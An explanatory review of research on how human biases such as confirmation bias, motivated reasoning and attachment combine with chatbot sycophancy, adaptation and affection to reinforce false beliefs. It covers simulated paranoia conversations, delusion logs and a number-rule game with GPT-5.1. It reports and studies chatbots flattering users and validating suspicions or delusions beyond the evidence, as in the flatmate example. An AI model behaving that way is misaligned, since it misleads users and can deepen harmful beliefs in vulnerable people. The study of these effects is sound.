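# How human biases and chatbot behaviour combine to create new risks

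## Human biases, chatbot tendencies and how they can interact

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. They tend to agree with users, adapt to them, and sound friendly and confident. Psychologists described most of the relevant human biases decades before such chatbots existed. Researchers are asking whether these biases and chatbot tendencies together create risks that neither would create alone, or only add one known risk to another.

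In an ordinary case, a woman tells a chatbot that her flatmate has twice gone to bed without saying good night, and that she thinks the flatmate is annoyed with her. The chatbot replies that her feeling makes sense and that going quiet is a common way of showing resentment, then asks whether she has noticed other signs. She says the kitchen door was shut on Sunday, and the chatbot answers that a pattern seems to be emerging. She doesn't mention that she is late with her half of the electricity bill, and she ends the chat by typing that at least somebody understands her. The flatmate started working an early shift last week, but this never comes up in the conversation.

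### What the user brings

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, and give too much weight to, information that fits what one already believes, as when someone counts a shut door as evidence of a grudge. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that the selectivity is usually unwitting, so a lawyer who argues one side on purpose is not an example of it. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and one concluding that it does not. Each camp found more fault with the methods of the study it disliked. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, notes that after reading a single study, and before seeing any criticism of it, both camps moved towards its conclusion. By the end, the two camps reported having moved further apart, but the experiment had no control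 group, and this result is much less certain than the finding that each camp judged the methods unevenly.

People can also go wrong when they have no stake in the answer. One way is positive testing, which means checking a guess only with examples that should come out true if the guess is right. Suppose the correct category is "small circles" and the guess is "small red circles". Someone who tests only small red circles will hear "yes" every time and never learn that small blue circles count too.

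Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, showed how this affects a conversation. They asked some of 58 women students to find out whether a stranger was an extravert, and the rest to find out whether the stranger was an introvert. Each student chose 12 interview questions from a list of 26. Those checking for extraversion favoured questions such as how the stranger would liven up a party, while those checking for introversion favoured questions about what makes it hard to open up. In a second experiment, participants carried out the interviews, and judges heard only the recorded answers. The judges rated people who had been asked the extravert's questions as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than the others. The choice of questions had influenced the answers without anyone lying. In a further experiment, participants still favoured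 questions that matched the trait they were checking for, even when offered a $25 prize for the most informative set.

The unpaid bill gives the woman a reason to engage in motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards the conclusion one would like to reach. She would rather believe that her flatmate is petty than that the complaint against her is legitimate. Kunda tested for this kind of reasoning with an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risks as mild. Men presumably held much the same beliefs about caffeine beforehand, so the women's wish to be safe is a likelier explanation than their prior beliefs.

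Kunda also argued that people cannot believe whatever they please. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they cannot find one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. A chatbot can weaken this constraint by supplying a respectable-sounding justification in seconds. It remains difficult to tell whether people favour a conclusion because they want it to be true or because they already believed it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists this among the field's open problems, along with whether the effect depends on a threat to a person's identity. For example, a coffee drinker may doubt bad news about coffee because they enjoy drinking it, or because being a coffee drinker is part of their identity.

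Someone who thinks "At least somebody understands me" about a chatbot is anthropomorphising it, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings, intentions or consciousness to something that is not human. Epley and colleagues connected anthropomorphism with loneliness in 2008, in work on how readily people see agency in "gadgets, gods, and greyhounds". *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chatbots and mental health, cites that work as one reason to expect isolated people to see more in a chatbot than is there.

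Attachment is an emotional bond, not an error of judgement. A person who is attached to someone seeks closeness to them and is distressed by separation, and most people have several such bonds. The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory in the 1960s to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and in 1987 Shaver and Hazan found similar patterns in adult romantic relationships. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) describes the two scales that researchers now commonly use, attachment anxiety and avoidance. People high in anxiety fear rejection and pursue intimacy intensely, while those high in avoidance dislike intimacy and keep their distance. People low on both scales are securely attached and tend to build trusting relationships.

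### How chatbots are trained and how they behave

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text. For each passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly, including text that is false or prejudiced. Developers then train it on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback). People score sample answers or pick the better of two, a second model usually learns to predict these ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot's parameters to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. Developers want answers that are accurate and good for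 the person over time, but the ratings are only a stand-in for this because they record whether someone liked an answer in the moment. Dohnány and colleagues call this gap proxy failure.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Researchers disagree on whether agreement counts as sycophancy only when the user is wrong. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, covers answers that follow the user's beliefs rather than the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) measures this by checking whether a model agrees with a user's wrong claim even though it answers correctly when the claim is left out. The paper treats flattery as a separate behaviour and distinguishes both from genuine agreement, where the user is right.

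This works well for arithmetic or capital cities, but it cannot settle the case of the flatmate, where there is no known answer to check against. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper, does not require a falsehood. It counts a reply as sycophantic if affirming the user has displaced independent judgement; politeness, warmth and honest agreement are not sycophantic on their own. By that standard, the reply about resentment was sycophantic even if the flatmate turns out to be furious, because two missed good nights were too little evidence.

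In adaptation, a chatbot adjusts its content and style to what the user has said, within a conversation or through stored memory. With each new message, the model receives the earlier conversation again as input, together with the developer's instructions and, in some products, saved notes about the user. This input doesn't change the model's parameters, but it does change the probabilities of the next words. Once the word "resentment" has appeared in the conversation, for example, the model is more likely to bring up resentment again. Dohnány and colleagues describe this as role play, in which the model takes on whatever character the conversation has set up. Users often want this adaptation, for instance when they ask for an explanation a child could follow.

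Companionship-reinforcing behaviour, such as expressing affection or trying to prolong the conversation, encourages an emotional bond. Dohnány and colleagues count sycophancy as a form of it, but the two are worth separating because an experimenter can vary one while holding the other constant. For example, a chatbot can be affectionate while telling someone they are wrong, or agree with them in a flat tone.

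Chatbots also tend towards fluent confidence, meaning that their wording is polished and assured whether or not the content is correct, because training on text rewards plausible continuations. A friend who is guessing will often sound unsure, so people can learn something from a friend's tone. A user who reads a chatbot's tone the same way will trust it too much when it is wrong.

### Three things "interaction" can mean

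Dohnány and colleagues argue that human biases and chatbot tendencies combine to create risks that neither would create alone. "Combine" could mean three different processes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Moderation means that an effect is stronger in some people or conditions than in others. Here it would mean that a chatbot tendency does more harm to people with more of a bias. A single reply is enough to produce this effect. To detect it, researchers have to measure people's bias, vary the chatbot's behaviour, and see whether the difference in harm between the chatbots grows as the bias increases. Researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot, but they can't randomly assign personalities. If lonely people fare worse with an affectionate chatbot, the cause might therefore be loneliness, poor health or having little to do in the evenings.

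In a feedback loop, each side's output becomes the other side's next input. The woman's suspicion led to the remark about resentment, the follow-up question led her to mention the shut door, and that led to talk of a pattern. This can happen even if she is no more biased than anyone else. If the belief is false and her confidence in it keeps growing, over one conversation or several, the result is a delusional spiral. Dohnány and colleagues call their account of such a feedback loop bidirectional belief amplification. To show that a loop exists, researchers have to measure both sides at successive turns and show that influence runs both ways, since both measurements would also rise if the chatbot influenced the user but not the reverse. A stronger test breaks the loop by giving some users replies written in advance, which cannot respond to anything they type, and checking whether their beliefs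 still strengthen as much.

Human biases can also affect a chatbot before any conversation starts. If the people who rate its answers for training enjoy hearing that they are right, they will give agreement high scores, and training on those scores will build their bias into the model. Ratings do seem to reward agreement. A chatbot trained this way agrees with everybody, including users who have no particular bias. Researchers who studied only its conversations would see this as an effect of the chatbot alone. To detect the raters' influence, they would need to compare models trained on different ratings, or versions of one model before and after such training.

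### Adding up, or more than the sum

The test for moderation needs at least four groups. Half the users have a marked bias and half do not. Within each half, some users talk to an agreeable chatbot and others to a neutral one, which is a model instructed or edited to neither affirm nor challenge the user. The numbers below are invented and represent the average rise in confidence in a false belief, on a 100-point scale.

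| Invented numbers | Neutral chatbot | Agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased user | 5 | 20 |
| Biased user | 15 | 30 if the risks add up; 45 if the result is more than the sum |

Bias alone adds 10 points (15 − 5), and agreeableness alone adds 15 (20 − 5). Two separate risks would therefore bring the last group to 5 + 10 + 15 = 30. A result of 45 leaves 15 points that neither risk explains, and those 15 would disappear if either the bias or the agreeableness were absent. Statisticians call this leftover the interaction term:

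45 − 15 − 20 + 5 = 15

If the result is 30, the term is zero. It can also be negative, which often happens when the biased users start out so sure of themselves that they can't become much surer.

Whether the combined effect is larger than expected depends on whether the two separate effects are expected to add or multiply. In the invented table, bias triples the rise and agreeableness quadruples it, so someone who expects them to multiply would predict 60 and call 45 less than expected. Comparing the result with the sum is more useful for judging how much harm the combination adds, because it counts the extra points directly.

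Snyder and Swann's first experiment already used this design, with human interviewers. Participants chose questions to check a guess about a stranger, and the experiment varied both the guess (extravert or introvert) and its credibility. Some participants heard that the guess came from the stranger's own personality test, while others had no reason to think it true or false. The guess strongly affected which questions they chose, but its credibility made no noticeable difference, and the experiment found no interaction between the two. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the experiment had 58 participants and detecting an interaction usually takes a far larger sample than detecting a simple difference between two groups.

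Many experiments fill in only part of such a table. An experiment that varies only the chatbot, without comparing more and less biased users, can show that agreeableness does harm, but not that bias makes the harm worse. A default chatbot, used as its developer supplies it with no added instruction to agree or disagree, may already be fairly agreeable. A small difference in harm between it and a deliberately agreeable version could mean that agreeableness is harmless, or that both versions were very agreeable.

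### Which bias meets which tendency

The definitions suggest some natural pairings. For example, Dohnány and colleagues suspect that people with anxious or avoidant attachment are especially susceptible to companionship-reinforcing behaviour, because a chatbot poses no risk of rejection and has no needs to accommodate. The harms listed here are predictions.

| Human side | Chatbot tendency it meets | Harm expected |
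|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Sycophancy | Growing certainty about a belief the evidence does not support |
| Positive testing | Sycophancy and adaptation, with answers built around the user's own guess | A wrong guess survives because nothing tests it |
| Motivated reasoning | Sycophancy with fluent confidence, which supplies the justification | People excuse their own conduct and see less reason to make amends |
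| Anthropomorphism | Companionship-reinforcing behaviour and a human-like style | Belief that the chatbot has a mind, and misplaced trust in it |
| Anxious attachment | Expressions of affection, constant availability | Dependence on the chatbot and distress when it changes or disappears |
| Avoidant attachment | Attention that asks for nothing in return | Withdrawal from other people |

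## The feedback-loop account and a simulation of paranoia

Dohnány and colleagues argue that the psychological risks of talking to a chatbot come from the combination of chatbot and user, and that the chatbot's faults, such as false statements or prejudice, cannot explain them alone. Examining only the reply or only the person would therefore miss the danger. For example, a reply like "anyone would feel that way" does no damage to someone upset about a lost football match, but it may harm someone who suspects their colleagues of plotting and has stopped seeing friends. Dohnány and colleagues set out this view in a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature Mental Health* in March 2026.

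In their preprint, Dohnány and colleagues put this more strongly, saying that the pair has effects nobody could predict from the biases of either side in isolation. This claim is reasonable if "in isolation" means without measuring how each side responds to the other. But someone who knew how far a reply moves the user, and how far the user's message moves the next reply, could work out roughly where a conversation was heading.

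### How the loop runs

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their team went to lunch without them and that it felt deliberate, but adds that they may be overthinking it. Sycophancy makes the chatbot likely to validate the suspicion, and adaptation makes it likely to elaborate, for instance by listing reasons why colleagues might shut someone out. The reply then gives the user new reasons for suspicion.

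The user then takes the reply as outside confirmation. Much of it rewords their own idea, but it is confidently written and comes from something that seems knowledgeable and has no stake in the office. Dohnány and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are, so they are unlikely to discount the agreement as they might a flatterer's.

The user is more certain in their next message and leaves out the remark about overthinking. Because the model works from the whole conversation, its next reply builds on a firmer claim than its first reply did.

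The user's belief about the colleagues can grow in this way, and so can the belief that the chatbot understands. Feeling understood gives the user more reason to trust what the chatbot writes about the colleagues, and less reason to talk to people who might point out that somebody simply forgot to ask. Dohnány et al. expect the loop to be most dangerous for people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence. When they apply the word "belief" to the chatbot, they mean it only as shorthand for describing the character that the model is playing.

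### Three hundred simulated conversations

To try out the idea, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played a human user and the other played the chatbot. Every conversation opened with the message about the missed lunch and ran for 10 turns.

The researchers wrote instructions for five kinds of user with various paranoid beliefs about the workplace, and for six chatbot personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. They ran 10 conversations for each of the 30 pairings of user and persona, for a total of 300. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message separately on a scale from 1 to 10.

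Dohnány and colleagues used time-lagged regressions to test whether the user and chatbot influenced each other. These regressions check whether one side's last message helps predict the other side's next one. They controlled for the combination of user and persona, the stage of the conversation, and each speaker's tendency to stay as paranoid as before. When a chatbot message was one unit more paranoid, the user's next message was on average 0.374 units more paranoid than those factors would predict. The corresponding figure from user to chatbot was 0.450. The preprint gave 0.365 and 0.524, so both effects remained but the gap between them shrank.

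If paranoia in the user's message rises by one unit, paranoia in the chatbot's reply rises by 0.450, which raises paranoia in the user's next message by only about 0.17 (0.450 × 0.374). Paranoia could still climb, because each speaker also carries over some of its own earlier paranoia, but influence in both directions does not necessarily produce a runaway spiral.

The simulation's main weakness is that no human took part. The 0.374 figure comes from a language model playing a worried employee, and language models tend to continue in the vein of the text they receive. A real employee might have found the chatbot creepy, got bored, or asked a colleague about the lunch. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation offers little evidence about human thinking, but they see it as evidence that the chatbot adapts to paranoia in unhelpful ways.

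Even that is hard to judge, because the researchers assigned the chatbot personas instead of testing its default behaviour. The personas were meant to imitate what a chatbot might turn into after long exposure to a user, which assumes part of what the loop is supposed to produce. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, also did the rating, so any quirk in how it expresses or recognises paranoia affects the whole experiment. The design could have tested for moderation, since it varied both the user's paranoia and the chatbot's persona, but the published regressions adjust for the pairings instead of testing whether some users react more strongly than others.

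An overlapping group of researchers later ran a study without the personas. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbot models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Another model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, played users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed. Over 810 conversations of up to 10 turns, the replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Simulated healthy users with the same six aims received significantly safer replies. This resembles moderation, but the study measured how concerning the replies were, not their effects on people.

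Weilnhammer and colleagues also intervened in the loop by replacing individual messages. They found the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern, then continued the conversation twice, once with that reply and once with a safer version. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning after the safer version, even five turns later. Rewriting the user's message just before the bad reply also made that reply safer. These comparisons are better evidence of causation than a lagged regression because the conversations being compared differed only in the one replaced message.

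The results show large differences between chatbots. They can't be used to estimate how often unsafe replies occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour, and GPT-5, the next best, averaged 3.02. When GPT-5 took over as both simulated user and judge, Claude's score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

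### Real people and a biased machine

Before any of this work on chatbots, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied real people interacting with an image classifier in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the first stage, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

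Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad. People's answers were inconsistent and therefore hard to predict from the faces, so the network could improve its score by favouring the more common answer, "more sad". When the researchers trained it on random answers with the same slight tilt towards "more sad", it classified every set as more sad. When they trained it on correct answers with that tilt, its bias stayed at 3%.

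In the last stage, 50 new people first did the task alone for 150 sets and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time on average. For another 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average across these sets and 61.4% in the final block. People had learned the bias and were applying it before they saw the network's answer.

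A parallel chain used only humans. Fifty people studied the answers from the first stage and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not reliably more than the people they had learned from. The next group saw these answers and hardly changed their own judgements. Two further groups received false information about where the answers came from, which separates the effect of the answers from the effect of trusting a machine.

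| Actual source of the answers | Source participants believed in | Rise in "more sad" first answers over baseline | Share of disagreements after which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (no reliable change) | 11% |

This is a four-group design like the invented table in the previous section, with a machine's bias as one factor and people's trust in machines as the other. The interaction term is 6.4 − 3.9 − 2.5 + 0.9 = 0.9 points, and the analysis found no reliable interaction. With 50 people per group, it could have missed a modest one. Still, in these figures the two influences appear to add together.

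In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the share by 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points, and an accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had influenced them equally.

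In these experiments, bias passed from one group of people into the network and from the network into another group. None of the participants was in a closed loop, because the network never received the answers of the people it influenced and so could not adapt to them. This is closer to the way raters' preferences enter a chatbot during training. The participants also had nothing personal at stake in the faces.

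### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Even if all of this is true, people who spiral with a chatbot might have spiralled anyway. People also built delusions around radio and television, which may have supplied the content without being the cause. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation against the feedback-loop account, using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Ten of them mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion.

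The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, an effect that fades over time. The effect can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each speaker to their own later messages. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot-to-user effect, the model fitted the conversations much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, where about 8 is conventionally significant). The chatbot's messages therefore helped predict what users would write, beyond what the users' own earlier messages predicted.

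A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would send another delusional message.

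These logs partly depart from the account by Dohnány and colleagues, in which the user's strengthened belief feeds the next reply. In the logs, the chatbot's own earlier text did more to keep the delusion going. This fits how chatbots work, since the model receives its own previous replies as input along with the user's messages. It also suggests that a chatbot that only stopped agreeing with users might continue a delusion it had already written into the conversation.

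Prediction over time is still weaker evidence than an experiment. A week without sleep, for example, could make a user's messages more delusional and also change what they ask the chatbot for. All 19 people had come to harm, so the logs include no one who received the same flattery and was unharmed. The labels also record what people wrote rather than how firmly they believed it, and human raters agreed only moderately on how to label the messages. Mehta and colleagues ruled out an experiment that would provoke delusional episodes because it would be unethical.

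### Shared delusions, echo chambers and yes-men

Dohnány and colleagues took their title from *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* summarises the account Lasègue and Falret gave in 1877, in which a dominant person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to a mentally sound person while they live closely together, isolated from others. The second person's delusion fades quickly once the two separate.

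A chatbot fits neither role well. It goes along with the user as the submissive partner does, but its replies sound authoritative, and it has no conviction of its own to pass on. Separation from the chatbot may also work less well, because a user who brings a delusion to a chatbot is in the position of the partner who started the delusion. In *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, separation relieved the sister who had taken on the delusions, but the sister who had started them remained psychotic.

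People also rarely adopt another person's delusions. *Folie à deux*, a report on two mothers and their sons, notes that many people with schizophrenia live with relatives who never share their delusions. Someone whose family won't accept an idea can open a chatbot at any hour.

A social media echo chamber consists of other people, and an algorithm selects from posts they wrote for a wider audience. A chatbot instead writes its reply for one reader, even about small details of that reader's life, with nobody else present to object. It can also behave like a companion, which a feed usually doesn't. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) place websites, social media feeds and chatbots on a scale of increasing personalisation. They note that people are partly aware of the algorithms behind their feeds, and suspect that a conversational format makes the tailoring harder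 to notice.

The closest human equivalent to a chatbot is a yes-man, but a yes-man isn't always available. Augustin and colleagues observe that human listeners get tired or irritated and eventually withdraw, whereas a chatbot can keep producing text. They cite a press report of a man with no history of mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking to one. A yes-man also wants something, such as a promotion, and a listener who knows this can discount his praise. Even a sincere friend expects some attention in return and might reject you. Dohnány and colleagues think socially anxious people could come to prefer chatbots because chatbots make no such demands, and so lose chances to check their beliefs with others.

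Chatbots tend to reverse their position too readily when challenged. A colleague who agreed that the team was plotting, then agreed that it wasn't as soon as someone objected, would soon look unreliable. A dissatisfied user can also give a chatbot new instructions or start a fresh conversation. This could be useful, because one sceptical question might be enough to get a sceptical answer, but the user who needs to ask it is the least likely to do so. The persistence that Mehta and colleagues found seems to conflict with this readiness to reverse, but a chatbot could well stick to a delusion while the user goes along with it and drop it once the user objects. Their statistical model counted only endorsements of delusions, so it can't show whether this happens.

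Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative. They don't know how common the loop is among people with mental health problems or in the general population, or how more personalised chatbots will affect it. They also suggest that, as chatbots become ubiquitous, they may influence most people more by seeming impartial and well informed than by offering companionship. The mislabelled groups in Glickman and Sharot's experiment give this some support. When another person's answer contradicted their own, participants changed their answer 32% of the time if they believed it came from an AI, and 11% of the time if they knew it came from a human.

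## A number-rule game with a chatbot that confirms the player's guess

Because provoking a delusion would be unethical, researchers can instead give people a harmless puzzle and have a chatbot confirm their wrong guesses. A number puzzle has a known solution, and few people care what it is, so motivated reasoning should play little part. The remaining bias is positive testing, which means trying only examples that fit the guess.

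### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, each student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and was told whether the set fitted. Students were asked to announce a rule only when they were highly confident of it. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

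Most students first guessed a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two". Someone with that guess might try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 99, 101, 103, and hear each time that the set fits. Every set that increases by two is also in increasing order, so these tests can never show that the guess is wrong. The player can find the mistake by trying a set that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, and learning that it fits as well.

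Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, and their mean ratio of sets that clashed with their stated reasons to sets that agreed was 1.79. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average, with a mean ratio of 0.24. For 18 of these 22, the announced rule included the reason they had given for their very first set.

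Some students kept the same idea even after hearing that it was wrong. One 19-year-old announced that each number is two more than the last. She then announced that the middle number is the average of the other two, that the gaps are equal, and that one always adds the same number, which are three ways of describing much the same thing. She found the right rule after 17 minutes. In all, 21 students eventually found it, but they had an experimenter to tell them when an announced rule was wrong, and Wason pointed out that real life has no such authority.

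### When positive testing is sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the problem is a poor fit between Wason's task and the habit of testing examples that match one's guess. Wason deliberately picked a rule so broad that the obvious guesses fall inside it. Had the rule been "three even numbers", a student who guessed "increasing by two" could have tried a positive test, such as 1, 3, 5, and heard "no". If a guess is too broad, only positive tests can show that it is wrong.

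They also showed that positive tests are usually the better choice when the thing to be explained is uncommon. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have an illness, and a doctor's guess about the risk factors picks out 100 people, half of whom are ill. If the doctor examines someone who fits the guess, the doctor has a 50 in 100 chance of finding a healthy person and learning that the guess is wrong. If the doctor examines someone who doesn't fit, the chance of finding an ill person is 50 in 9,900, or about 1 in 200, so the positive test is 99 times as likely to reveal the mistake.

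In general, if the guess and the truth each cover about the same share, *p*, of all cases, the advantage of the positive test is (1 − *p*) / *p*, which favours positive testing whenever *p* is below one half. So the students in Wason's experiment were using a reasonable habit in a situation designed to make it fail, and people seldom know in advance whether they are in such a situation.

The doctor's advantage depends on seeing patients whose health is unrelated to the doctor's guess. It disappears if someone else sends only patients who will confirm the guess.

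### Search terms that lean one way

A source can confirm a person's guess without flattering them. Stafford's *Confirmation bias in search* gives the example of someone looking up the "health benefits of coriander". Pages that contain "health benefits" match more of the query than other pages, so they have an advantage in the results.

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this with 9,906 people. In one, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they believed it was, and wrote a search term. The healthier they thought it was, the more their term tended to lean towards benefits (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had chosen the term to confirm what they believed, and without them the correlation was still 0.31. When the researchers set the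 topics, such as nuclear energy or gas prices, the correlations were weaker, between 0.13 and 0.24, and most search terms didn't lean either way.

They then assigned the search terms at random so that people's earlier beliefs could not explain the outcome. Some people searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" and others for "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a further check, everyone saw the same balanced results, whichever term they thought had produced them. The difference in beliefs disappeared, so the search results had changed people's beliefs, not the wording of the query.

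Answers from ChatGPT-3.5, an early version, had a similar effect on 774 people, even though they acknowledged the opposing view. The effect was smaller than Google's for nuclear energy, about equal for gas prices and larger for crime rates. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the chatbot was generally worse than the search engine.

Another study traced how people's beliefs shape their search terms and how the search results then shape their beliefs. People rated the health effects of caffeine and wrote a search term. Half then used their own term, while the others all searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Earlier beliefs predicted later ones more strongly among people who used their own term (a slope of 0.64, against 0.55). This is a small statistical interaction between people's earlier beliefs and how closely the source followed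 their wording. Most of the influence of earlier beliefs remained after the balanced search, so the choice of words can explain only a modest part of why beliefs persist.

In an experiment with 793 people, a chatbot instructed to give several perspectives on age and mental ability left people with a more positive view of ageing than one instructed to give the most relevant answer. People rated the two chatbots equally useful. Having people run a second search of their own made no such difference to their views.

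### What happens when evidence comes from the guess

In February 2026, Batista and Griffiths worked out how someone who reasons perfectly would be affected by a chatbot that never states a falsehood but chooses its examples to suit the user's current guess. They count this as sycophancy. That is a broader use of the word than flattery or agreement, though such replies do validate the guess more than the facts warrant.

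Their analysis uses Bayes' rule, which gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule multiplies the current belief in each hypothesis by the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose many users each give hypothesis h1 a probability of 0.70 and its rival h2 a probability of 0.30. A test always yields result A if h1 is true, but if h2 is true it yields A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. In line with their beliefs, 70% of users tell the chatbot that their guess is h1 and 30% tell it h2. The chatbot then gives each user a result of the kind their guess would produce if it were true, and the user takes that result as a fact about the world.

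Everyone who named h1 sees A. So do a fifth of those who named h2, which is 6% of all users, and the remaining 24% see B. For the 76% who see A, Bayes' rule gives:

belief in h1 after A = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.70 / 0.76 = 0.92

For those who see B, belief in h1 drops to 0, because h1 never yields B. The average over all users is:

0.76 × 0.92 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.70

The average is exactly where it started, but no individual is still at 0.70. The same holds for any number of hypotheses and results, because the results turn up exactly as often as the users' own beliefs predict, and evidence of that kind cannot shift beliefs on average. In symbols, with *d* for a result:

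Σ p(d) × p(h1 | d) = Σ p(d | h1) × p(h1) = p(h1)

A second A would raise a user's belief in h1 from 0.92 to 0.98. If users keep naming guesses in line with their current beliefs, about 70% of them end up certain of h1 and about 30% certain of h2, whichever hypothesis is true. If the results came from the world instead, users' beliefs would depend heavily on which hypothesis is true. If h2 were true, only a fifth of users would see A first, and average belief in h1 would fall to about 0.18 after a single result.

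The calculation assumes that users sometimes name the hypothesis they think less likely. If they all named h1, they would all see A, and the average would rise to 0.92. It also assumes that users don't know how the chatbot picks its examples. A user who knew would learn nothing from the examples and would stay at 0.70. Simulations of a perfectly rational user address this complication.

The users in this argument are unbiased. They weigh the evidence correctly but go wrong because of how it reached them. If the argument holds, a chatbot can make unbiased people overconfident, and human bias would at most make the overconfidence worse.

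### The game with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a modified version of Wason's game. The true rule was "even numbers". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess about the rule and received further sets of numbers as examples, all of which fitted the true rule. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The study had five conditions, which differed in how participants got their examples.

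| Condition | Where the examples came from | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | Drawn at random from all sets of even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Chatbot instructed to give examples that go against the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable tone | Chatbot instructed to sound agreeable | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Chatbot instructed to give examples that fit the guess | 8.4% |
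| Default | Chatbot with no added instruction | 5.9% |

Participants also rated how likely their guess was to be right. From the first round to the third, this confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 points with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 points with random sequences. The problem is clearest among people who never found the rule. Those who played with the confirming chatbot ended the game 10.5 points more confident than they began, while those who played with the disconfirming chatbot ended it 15.8 points less confident.

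The evidence for an effect on confidence is therefore solid, but the evidence for an effect on discovery is weaker. Participants found the rule five times as often with random sequences as with the default chatbot, but random sequences are also far more varied, so the gap may not be due only to whether the examples confirm the guess. The confirming and disconfirming conditions are a closer comparison because a chatbot chose the examples in both. The difference in discovery between them (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant (p = .143), but it may still be real, since an experiment with roughly 110 people per group would often miss a gap of six points.

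Oddly, random examples beat examples chosen to contradict the guess. One possible reason is that a counterexample can rule out the player's guess without ruling out a similar one. If the guess is "increasing by two", a chatbot might offer 2, 4, 8, which rules out that guess but not "increasing even numbers". A random set such as 48, 6, 20 rules out both. Klayman and Ha note that only about one in six random sets of three numbers is in increasing order, so after two random sets the chance that a player has seen only increasing sets is about 1 in 36. The published results don't establish whether this explains the difference.

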